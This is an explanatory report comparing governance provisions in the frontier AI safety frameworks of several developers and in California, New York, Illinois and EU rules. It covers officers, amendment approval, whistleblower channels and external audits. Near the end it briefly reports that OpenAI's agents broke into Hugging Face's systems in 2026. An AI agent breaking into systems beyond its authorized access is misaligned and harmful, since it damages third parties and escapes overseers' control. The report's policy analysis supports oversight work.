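# Governance provisions in the safety frameworks of xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

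## What governance provisions do in a safety framework

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of the most capable AI models sets out how it will test those models for severe risks and what it will do when it finds one. These are risks of mass harm, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, or loss of human control over a system. Companies give the document different titles, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, but the contents overlap a good deal. Typically the developer defines capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a model would be dangerous without extra protection), commits to evaluations that show how close a model is to them, and lists the security measures and restrictions that apply once a model reaches one.

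Most frameworks also have a governance section, which covers who decides, who checks and how the company may change the document. Its four most important provisions are a responsible officer, approval for changes, a route for reporting noncompliance, and external review.

The research nonprofit METR introduced the idea of such a framework in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. When METR surveyed the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed ones. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists xAI (Elon Musk's AI company), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon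 among them. Signatories without a framework promised to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more companies joined later, and METR's March 2025 edition of the survey covered twelve frameworks. The Seoul commitments are voluntary, but since 1 January 2026 a California statute, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a framework. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains similar provisions for companies that sign it.

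The signatories promised rather little on governance. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA) commits them to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". They must also explain "how, if at all," outsiders help assess the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it, so a company could comply with that paragraph by explaining that no outsider does. A signatory that changes its approach must publish an update with reasons, but the text does not require anyone in particular to approve the change first. It also does not cover reporting noncompliance.

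Counting which companies have a governance section therefore shows little. METR's December 2025 edition credits all twelve companies with some form of accountability and some policy on updates. Naver, a South Korean internet company, gets credit for its update policy because it says its framework "will be continuously updated". G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, gets the same credit for requiring its executive committee to approve every change.

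### How a departure becomes the rule

Research on accidents suggests why the difference matters. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, the rubber seals between the segments of a booster rocket. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at the boosters' manufacturer had advised against launching below 53°F. It was 36°F that morning, and managers overruled them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan started her study of the launch expecting to find managers who broke safety rules. She told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that the actions she had taken for violations turned out to be "completely consistent with NASA rules". Over several years engineers had found damage to the seals, applied fixes and watched the shuttle come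 back, until NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan calls this normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept repeated departures from a rule as normal because no harm has followed.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers face the same process. The paper lists four mechanisms behind it: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy (the division of labor keeps warnings from people who could act on them) and the erosion of independent oversight.

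In a hypothetical case, a developer's framework requires an evaluation for help with biological weapons before each major release. The launch date is close and the evaluation needs three more weeks, so the product team postpones it until after the release. Nothing bad happens, and the team does the same at the next release. By the third, the requirement looks like a formality, and the team asks to delete it. Governance provisions can specify who must approve the postponement and the deletion, who can report what the team did and to whom, and who outside the company would learn of it.

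The four provisions apply at different points in this story. The first postponement is easiest when nobody in particular has to sign for it, and naming a responsible officer gives that job to a specific person. Repeated postponement depends on the news staying inside the team, and a reporting route can carry it outside. Change approval applies to the request to delete the requirement, after which skipping it would break no rule. External review applies to the whole sequence, because everyone inside the company, including the officer, faces the same launch date.

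These provisions do not guarantee a good outcome. Barkett and colleagues warn that normalization works through rule-following, so adding rules or accountability mechanisms is unlikely to be enough. An officer under the same pressure as the team can follow the procedure and still approve every postponement. They propose measures that go further than a clause in a document: safety staff whose power to halt a launch does not depend on the managers who want to ship, written answers to safety objections, and outside evaluators who do not need the developer's permission.

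### The four provisions

A responsible officer is the holder of a named post who is accountable for carrying out the framework or for a decision under it. Naming the post is useful because anyone investigating a release can establish who held it at the time. At Cohere, a Canadian developer of models for businesses, the chief executive has delegated the final decision on whether a product is safe to release to the Chief Scientist, according to the passages that METR quotes. Nvidia, the chipmaker, instead refers to "separate teams tasked with risk management". Phrases like this and "senior leadership" are weaker because it is unclear who belongs to the group, and each member can assume that another has checked. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, promises to appoint a member of staff to report to its board every quarter on the policy's progress, but doesn't give the post a title.

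The scope of responsibility matters too. Cohere's clause covers the release decision, but someone responsible for the whole framework would also have to notice if a required evaluation had not taken place.

Change approval means that a specified person or body must approve an amendment to the framework before it takes effect. It differs from deployment approval, because a company can have a strict procedure for launching models without specifying who may change the rules behind it. In the invented case, the launch committee might have refused the third release, but it can't enforce the requirement if the team can get it deleted. Magic's board, for example, must approve any increase in the thresholds that trigger the company's dangerous-capability evaluations, with input from outside advisers.

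"Reviewed by" is a weaker requirement than "approved by", even when the reviewer is senior and the review happens before the amendment is made. An approver can block an amendment by objecting, but "reviewed by" leaves open whether the company can proceed despite a reviewer's objection.

Approval alone doesn't show whether an amendment was good. Barkett and colleagues concede that the revision histories of these frameworks could reflect either drift or learning under difficult conditions. As a partial test, they suggest checking whether revisions follow new safety information, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest drift. Outsiders can only attempt this test if a company publishes what it changed, when and why. That is a reason to value the public updates promised in Seoul, even though they fall short of approval.

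Noncompliance reporting is a stated process for staff to report departures from the framework, with a recipient and some protection for the person who reports. A general whistleblower policy counts only if it covers breaches of the framework. Such policies usually cover crime, fraud or danger to the public, and a postponed evaluation may not look like any of these. The employee would have to argue that skipping the test is dangerous, which is hard to do from inside the company when two releases have gone out without it and nothing has happened. *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, a qualitative study of hospitals, found that staff were widely uncertain about raising a problem once the people around them treated it as normal. One participant described a clinician who found the hospital's procedure for requesting blood oddly loose when he arrived but then got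 used to it. If the company has written that any departure from the framework is reportable, the employee needs to show only that the evaluation did not happen.

Naming someone to receive safety concerns and protecting the staff who raise them address different problems. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979, operators had long handled small anomalies informally. Barkett and colleagues write that safety-relevant information existed in the plant but never reached the people with the authority to act on it. Staff who know where to report a concern may still keep quiet. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, list the usual reasons: fear of retaliation, a belief that nothing will change, and worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement.

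External review is examination by people outside the company, and its types differ in what those outsiders examine. In a model evaluation, they test the model. In a compliance review, they check whether the company followed its framework. Homewood and colleagues also distinguish the adequacy review, in which reviewers judge whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. Suppose the invented developer hired an outside firm to test its model for hacking ability. The firm could test the model well and publish every result honestly without learning that the company had skipped its own biological evaluation. A compliance reviewer could discover the omission without running the model.

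How much such a reviewer finds depends on access. Homewood and colleagues sort the possible evidence into four types: structural (published documents, organization charts), procedural (internal reports), operational (such as staff interviews) and technical (codebases, monitoring systems). In what they call a "minimalist" review, the reviewer sees only structural evidence and the company announces only that a review took place. Such a review would almost certainly miss a postponed evaluation. Independence matters too, because reviewers want to keep large clients, and a firm that also sells the company other services, such as model evaluations, has a further reason to be lenient. Barkett and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, as a warning. Boeing's own employees, acting as representatives of the US aviation regulator, carried out much of the safety certification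 that the regulator nominally oversaw.

### Four levels of commitment

Two companies can address the same provision but make very different commitments. A four-level scale captures most of the difference. The examples below come from the frameworks as METR quoted them in December 2025. Anthropic has since replaced the version quoted in the last row.

| Level | What the company has written | Specimen |
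|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing that meets the definition | Naver on change approval: the framework "will be continuously updated", with no approver |
| Discretionary | "May", "where appropriate" or similar | Magic on external review: its engineers run evaluations "potentially in collaboration with external advisers" |
| Committed | A plain undertaking | G42 on change approval: its Executive Leadership Committee approves changes |
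| Committed and checked from outside | An undertaking, plus outsiders who verify that the company keeps it | Anthropic, version 2.2: a yearly "third-party review that assesses whether we adhered to this policy's main procedural commitments" |

Discretionary provisions differ from commitments more than they appear to, because a company can comply with them by doing nothing. Homewood and colleagues cite a sentence in Anthropic's 2025 policy under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. Anthropic would comply even if it consulted nobody. They recommend replacing such clauses with if-then commitments, in which the company states the condition that obliges it to act. The same applies to the other provisions. If the invented developer had written that it would run the biological evaluation "where appropriate", postponing it would not have been a breach,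 and there would have been nothing to report.

A provision that says a company "will" do something "where appropriate" therefore counts as discretionary. The scale measures how firmly a company has bound itself, so an unqualified promise to have amendments approved by the executives who want the launch still counts as committed.

Under G42's framework, the team in the postponed-evaluation example could not delete the requirement by itself. The company's Frontier AI Governance Board would have to propose the deletion, and the Executive Leadership Committee would have to approve it. The board's members are the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. A colleague who objected could go to the board, which investigates reports of noncompliance and escalates material cases to the committee. But in the passages that METR quotes,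 G42 offers that colleague no protection, and the board that hears the complaint is also the one that would propose the deletion. G42 also promises an annual external review "to ensure adequacy". The reviewer might ask why a requirement had been removed, but would learn about the untested releases only if the review also covered compliance. Homewood and colleagues count G42 among the companies that have promised a compliance review, but the sentence about adequacy does not by itself promise one.

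### What silence in a document can prove

These grades all apply to published text, and a company may have practices that its framework doesn't mention. For example, it may have an internal procedure for granting exceptions, or an ethics hotline that would accept a report about a skipped evaluation. Outsiders would have difficulty finding out, and Homewood and colleagues point out that even directors and senior managers may not know whether their company is following its framework. The grades can also overstate what a company does in practice, since organizations sometimes keep complaint channels and committees because others expect them to, as *Organizational inaction sustains destructive leadership in healthcare* argues of hospitals and clinics.

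A claim that a framework lacks a provision applies only to a particular version, so it needs a date. In March 2025, METR found no accountability measures in xAI's framework, which was then a draft. By December, xAI had replaced the draft, and METR found some accountability measures in the new version.

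## What the law requires of governance sections

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and comply with them. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start to apply in 2027. In Europe, a code sets stricter rules than SB 53 on who inside a company is responsible for risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have signed at least part of it, but Meta has refused to sign.

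### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to have a framework and an anonymous reporting channel. The statute, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning and other later modifications. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a big company can't avoid being classed as large by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

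Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google all earn far more than $500 million a year, so their status depends on how much computing power they have put into a model. Outsiders can't easily check that, and SB 53 doesn't create a public list of the companies it covers. New York and Illinois will each publish a list of large developers that have filed a disclosure statement, which should make it easier to tell which companies qualify.

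### What a framework must contain

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics. Most concern managing risk, such as capability thresholds, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model inside the company. Governance comes up in the topics on internal practices, third parties and updates.

The developer must describe how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". This requirement doesn't mention an officer, a board or a committee. Cohere's delegation of release decisions to its Chief Scientist would satisfy it, and Nvidia's "separate teams tasked with risk management" might too.

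The topic on third parties covers their use in assessing catastrophic risks and the measures against them, which means testing models and safeguards. The enacted text does not require an outside audit of whether the company followed its framework. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft would have required one every year, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

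The statute requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review can end without any change. If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The statute doesn't define "material" or require anyone in particular to approve the change.

Under SB 53, a developer could delete the biological evaluation from its safety framework, operate under the shorter framework, and publish the change with its reasons up to 30 days later. The law sets no standard for how good those reasons must be. But publication gives outsiders the dates and explanations they need to judge whether the developer was responding to new safety information or to a competitor.

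The law also makes skipped evaluations harder to hide. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, how third-party evaluators were involved and the other steps it took to fulfill the framework. A developer that had postponed its biological evaluation would have no results to report. Claiming to have done the evaluation would break the statute's ban on materially false or misleading statements about compliance, which exempts only reasonable statements made in good faith. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

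### The employee channel

SB 53 goes furthest on noncompliance reporting, which the Seoul commitments omit. It requires large developers to provide a reasonable internal process through which certain employees can report anonymously. These employees must believe in good faith that their information indicates either a violation of the statute's transparency chapter or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

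That chapter obliges the developer to comply with its own framework, so breaking the framework is itself a reportable violation. An employee who knew about the skipped biological evaluation could report it without having to argue that skipping it was dangerous. The company would have to update the employee monthly on its investigation and share reports and responses quarterly with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report.

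SB 53 also forbids retaliation against these employees when they report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with authority to investigate. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, employees can sue over retaliation themselves and recover attorney's fees.

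The main weakness is that few people qualify as a "covered employee", defined as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. An engineer on the product team who noticed that nobody had run the evaluation would probably not be covered. California's general whistleblower statute would still protect that engineer's right to report a violation, but the company would not have to open its anonymous channel to them.

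Since January 2026, the statute has required large developers to have a process for reporting noncompliance, but it doesn't require their frameworks to mention that process. A developer may therefore have one even if its framework doesn't mention it.

### Does the penalty reward vague promises?

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies if the developer fails to publish a compliant document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a critical safety incident or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". One million dollars is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and negligible for Microsoft or Amazon.

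The law's provision on a company's own framework is unusual because the company writes the rule that the state enforces. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends this general approach. Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

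But the approach seems to penalize precision. Suppose a company promises to test whether each major release could help someone build biological weapons, and to have its chief scientist approve any exception. If it skips a test without that approval, it breaks its framework and can be fined. A company that promises to test "where appropriate", with oversight from "senior leadership", could skip the same test without breaking its framework, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording.

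The usual reply is that the law requires certain content, so companies can't write as little as they like. A framework that left out internal governance would not comply, and publishing it would also be a violation. The legislature found that not all developers' reporting is "consistent and sufficient" and called for mandatory, standardized and objective reporting, which supports a demanding reading of the law. The transparency reports add some pressure, since even a company with a vague framework has to summarize what it did before each release.

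This reply addresses omission better than vagueness. The developer has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the statute sets no minimum level of detail, so a sentence about oversight by senior leadership describes an approach, though thinly. New York's law covers the same ten topics in almost the same words but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which would make that sentence harder to defend. California could still ask for more detail. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state faces as implementation begins.

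The small penalty weakens the objection somewhat, because if $1 million is too little to make Microsoft keep an expensive promise, it is also too little to make Microsoft rewrite its framework. A lawsuit by the state would also bring bad publicity, however. Since the law took effect, Meta and Microsoft have added governance provisions and xAI has removed some, but all three had other reasons to revise their documents, so their behavior doesn't settle the matter. The incentive to be vague is probably real, and it should be strongest in governance sections, where the statute is least specific about what a company must write.

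### What the EU Code adds

The EU's Code of Practice is much more specific about internal responsibility. Independent experts drafted the Code, which was published on 10 July 2025. Providers of general-purpose AI models can use it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its governance provisions are in the Safety and Security chapter, which is relevant only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

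Signatories to that chapter must define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the organization. The chapter divides the work into overseeing how the company manages risk, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. A company can satisfy this requirement by giving oversight to a board committee or another independent body, and by giving the monitoring role to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development, such as a chief risk officer. The framework must describe how the company has allocated these responsibilities.

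Separating the monitoring role from product development reduces a conflict of interest that could remain if a company only named an officer. In the example of the postponed evaluation, an executive responsible for the launch date would have a strong reason to approve each delay. An executive without that responsibility would have less reason to do so, though they would still work for the same company.

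The people responsible must also have adequate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. For example, a risk officer can't insist on a three-week evaluation without the computing power to run it.

Signatories undertake to promote a healthy approach to risk among the staff who manage it. The chapter gives examples of indicators: leaders explain the framework to staff, employees can challenge decisions, the company tells staff about its whistleblower policy every year, and it doesn't retaliate against workers who take concerns about systemic risk to the authorities. These indicators are not separate obligations, so the Code is weaker than SB 53 on noncompliance reporting.

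Signatories must test their models and also have independent outside evaluators test them. They are exempt from the outside testing in some cases, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Each company itself assesses whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it, at least every 12 months once the model is on the market. It can use outside auditors for this assessment but doesn't have to.

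The Code requires each framework update to have a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. The company must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, access to the update within five business days. As in California, the rules don't specify who in the company must approve the update. The Code is weaker than SB 53 on publication because it calls only for a summary of the framework, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

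As of September 2026, the signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google (which owns Google DeepMind), Microsoft and OpenAI for the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, declining the chapters on transparency and copyright. This makes no difference for governance, because xAI has still accepted the same measures on responsibility and external evaluation as Microsoft and Amazon.

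Meta has not signed the Code. According to Euronews (2025), the company objected that signing would hold back innovation and said Europe had chosen "the wrong path on AI". Meta must still comply with the AI Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers that don't adhere to the Code must demonstrate compliance by other means. The Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company of Meta's size, such a fine is a far bigger threat than any penalty in SB 53.

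### New York and Illinois

New York's Governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows SB 53, with the same compute and revenue tests, ten topics and 30-day deadline for publishing a material change with a justification. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and also apply when a company breaches its own framework.

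Large developers must give the state the names of three contacts, one of them responsible for receiving official inquiries. That person need not have any authority over the framework, so the requirement falls short of a responsible officer. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's final law omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. An office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the law, and could use them to explain how much detail "in detail" requires.

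Illinois has gone further than either state. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Its disclosure and whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law's anonymous channel for employees closely follows California's, including the narrow definition of a covered employee.

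Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the only one of the three states to require an audit. Every year, a large developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance with the section of the law on frameworks. That section obliges the developer to comply with its own framework, so the audit must check whether it has done so. SB 53 requires no such review. A properly conducted audit should reveal that the hypothetical developer released two models without the evaluation its framework required.

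The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, and describe and explain any material deviations. The report must also assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementation. Illinois doesn't directly require a framework to name a responsible officer, but a company without such an officer should expect the auditor to report that.

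The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. This is much better access than in the "minimalist" review that Homewood and colleagues describe. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make payment depend on the audit's result. These independence rules don't clearly stop the auditor from selling the company other services, such as model evaluations. The penalties match New York's, and a company can be fined solely for failing to get an audit.

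Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states. If so, Illinois's external audit requirement would in effect apply nationwide from 2028.

### Auditors, the White House accord and enforcement

An audit requirement depends on having competent auditors. The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would create a state registry of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditor misconduct. The bill doesn't require developers to hire an auditor, so it would complement a law like SB 315.

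On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary federal agreement. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which leaves out Microsoft and Amazon. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Meta has refused the EU Code, but by signing the accord it publicly promised to accept outside scrutiny.

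As of late November 2026, no lawsuit by California's Attorney General under SB 53 appears to be public, though an unannounced investigation could be under way. The state's first annual summaries of safety incidents and employee reports are due from January 2027.

The law's limits became a political issue after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considered this a mistake. The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The duty to comply with one's own framework has no such limit, so the framework's exact wording matters. A developer whose framework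 promised to contain its agents during testing could face a penalty for failing to do so even if nobody was hurt.

More legislation may follow. On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for further AI safety laws, including safety and security standards and ongoing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

None of these instruments requires a particular person or body to approve an amendment before it takes effect. In the table, "required" means binding on companies that are subject to a law or have signed the EU Code. "Encouraged" covers voluntary pledges, examples of good practice, and rules that require a company to disclose or assess an arrangement but not to have one.

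| Instrument | Responsible officer | Change approval | Noncompliance reporting | External review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Not addressed; framework describes "internal governance practices" | Not addressed; changes published with reasons within 30 days | Required: anonymous channel for covered employees | Encouraged: framework describes use of third parties |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Required: responsibilities allocated at every level | Not addressed; changelog required | Encouraged: whistleblower policy and non-retaliation as signs of healthy culture | Required for models, with exceptions; encouraged for compliance |
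| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Not addressed; contact for inquiries only | Not addressed; same 30-day rule | Not addressed | Encouraged: framework describes use of third parties "in detail" |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Encouraged: auditor assesses designation of senior personnel, from 2028 | Not addressed; same 30-day rule, from 2028 | Required: anonymous channel for covered employees, from 2027 | Required: annual compliance audit, from 2028 |
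| AB 1405 (California, 2025 text) | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed; reports concern auditors' misconduct | Not addressed as a duty; registry of auditors |
| White House accord | Encouraged: board committee, with no officer reported | No such term reported | No such term reported | Encouraged: external auditor |

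## The comparison standard: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the first detailed safety frameworks, so they are the natural comparison for the other four companies. Their governance provisions differ widely. Anthropic requires its board to approve every amendment and commissions an outside check of its compliance about once a year. OpenAI's leadership decides on amendments, and Google DeepMind's framework doesn't identify anyone who must approve them.

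| Provision | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible officer | Committed and checked from outside: Responsible Scaling Officer | Committed: chief executive or a delegate makes final decisions | Absent: review bodies instead of a post |
| Change approval | Committed and checked from outside: board | Committed: leadership, on the advice of an internal group | Absent |
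| Noncompliance reporting | Committed and checked from outside: several recipients, anonymity, no retaliation | Committed: general policy on raising concerns covers the framework | Absent |
| External review | Compliance: committed and checked from outside. Risk Reports: committed in narrow circumstances | Discretionary | Discretionary for models, absent for compliance |

The OpenAI and Google grades apply to texts from 2025, and either company may have replaced its text since. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

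### Anthropic's officer, board and reporting channel

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. It makes a Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for carrying out the whole policy. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy and monitors whether the work has enough resources. In the example of the postponed evaluation, one identifiable person would be accountable for both the release and the missing test.

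The post also combines duties that could conflict. The officer proposes amendments, decides how to interpret unclear wording and receives complaints about noncompliance. An officer who wanted to help the product team could read the evaluation requirement so loosely that postponing the test didn't count as a breach. Version 3.4 also doesn't bar the officer from running research or product development, while the EU Code's example of a chief risk officer doesn't have this combination of roles.

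The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board must approve them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body intended to hold Anthropic to its public mission. The trust can object to an amendment but can't veto it. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog, whereas SB 53 allows a company 30 days to publish.

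The reporting channel has become much stronger. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, staff could report noncompliance anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. They can now choose among recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. When a complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, protect the people who make them from retaliation and update the board every quarter, including on reports it couldn't substantiate. Anthropic's update log (2026) describes a revised internal policy, published in March, that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

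This channel is open to all staff, so unlike the one SB 53 requires, it would cover a product engineer who noticed the missing evaluation. The engineer could also speak publicly, because Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former employees from raising safety concerns. If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board but only "may" tell the public.

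### What the yearly compliance review can find

Anthropic must commission a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's "main procedural commitments". Anthropic gets high grades on the other provisions because of this review, since keeping an officer, obtaining board approval and running a reporting channel are all procedural commitments. But Anthropic doesn't list which commitments are the main ones or promise to publish the result. It has conflict-of-interest rules for the outsiders who review its Risk Reports, but none for this reviewer.

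The reviewer also has fewer firm requirements to check than under earlier versions, which committed Anthropic to specified safeguards at each capability level. Version 3.4 has no fixed list of evaluations. Many of Anthropic's plans for better safeguards now appear in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals the company calls "not hard commitments". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its reports on time and sent them to the board, but weak testing might not breach any procedure.

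Anthropic's history includes a small version of the postponed-evaluation story. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It argued that the delay had improved the evaluations, and it extended the interval to six months in the new version of the policy. It also reported some other lapses:

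- It had changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required.
- Some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.
- It had not designed the evaluations in one domain to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. It concluded from them that its policies needed more flexibility and that it had to track compliance better.

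Anthropic missed a testing deadline by three days, judged that no harm had followed and then relaxed the deadline. This resembles the pattern Vaughan found at NASA, although the delay was trivial and testing less often may well be safer than testing in a rush. Unlike NASA, Anthropic published the lapse together with the change, so outsiders can judge its explanation.

### When outsiders must review a Risk Report

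Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses the danger from the company's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why the company continues to develop and release them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then send it to the board and the trust. If their case depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies already create, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

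Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a report meets two conditions. First, the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. This threshold is crossed when Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when Anthropic sees or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, probably because of automation. Second, the public version of the report omits so much that an outside researcher couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions.

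The officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each decide that the redactions are that serious. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and could object. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share it with a larger group, all staff with regular clearance. The company attributed the change to its growth and to the sensitivity of some of the information.

A summary table in the policy describes outside review more broadly. It includes the review in Anthropic's plan for models that cross the research threshold, with no condition about redactions. But according to a footnote, the table adds no separate commitments, so the narrower rule applies.

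Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. This is the strongest part of the arrangement, because management can't prevent a review that the trust wants. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. They must also have incentives to be candid, which rules out a firm that depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue. They can publish criticism of the company as long as they protect confidential information.

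The outside reviewers enter the process late, however. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for their public comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the officer have usually made their decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the board and the trust consider the report, but it hasn't committed to that.

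In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund criticized the narrow trigger. They welcomed the Risk Reports, particularly their coverage of internal models, but objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic's explanation is that no well-established organizations or procedures exist for such reviews. Williams and Freund replied that the company could help create them, for example by committing to work with them.

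The first condition may now apply. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which cites Gizmodo, Anthropic warned prospective investors on 2 November 2026 that it might be approaching the research threshold. In a revised filing on 10 November, it treated the threshold as already met. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August, so the next one is due by February 2027. If that report covers models past the threshold and Anthropic redacts it heavily, the company must give outside reviewers a fuller version.

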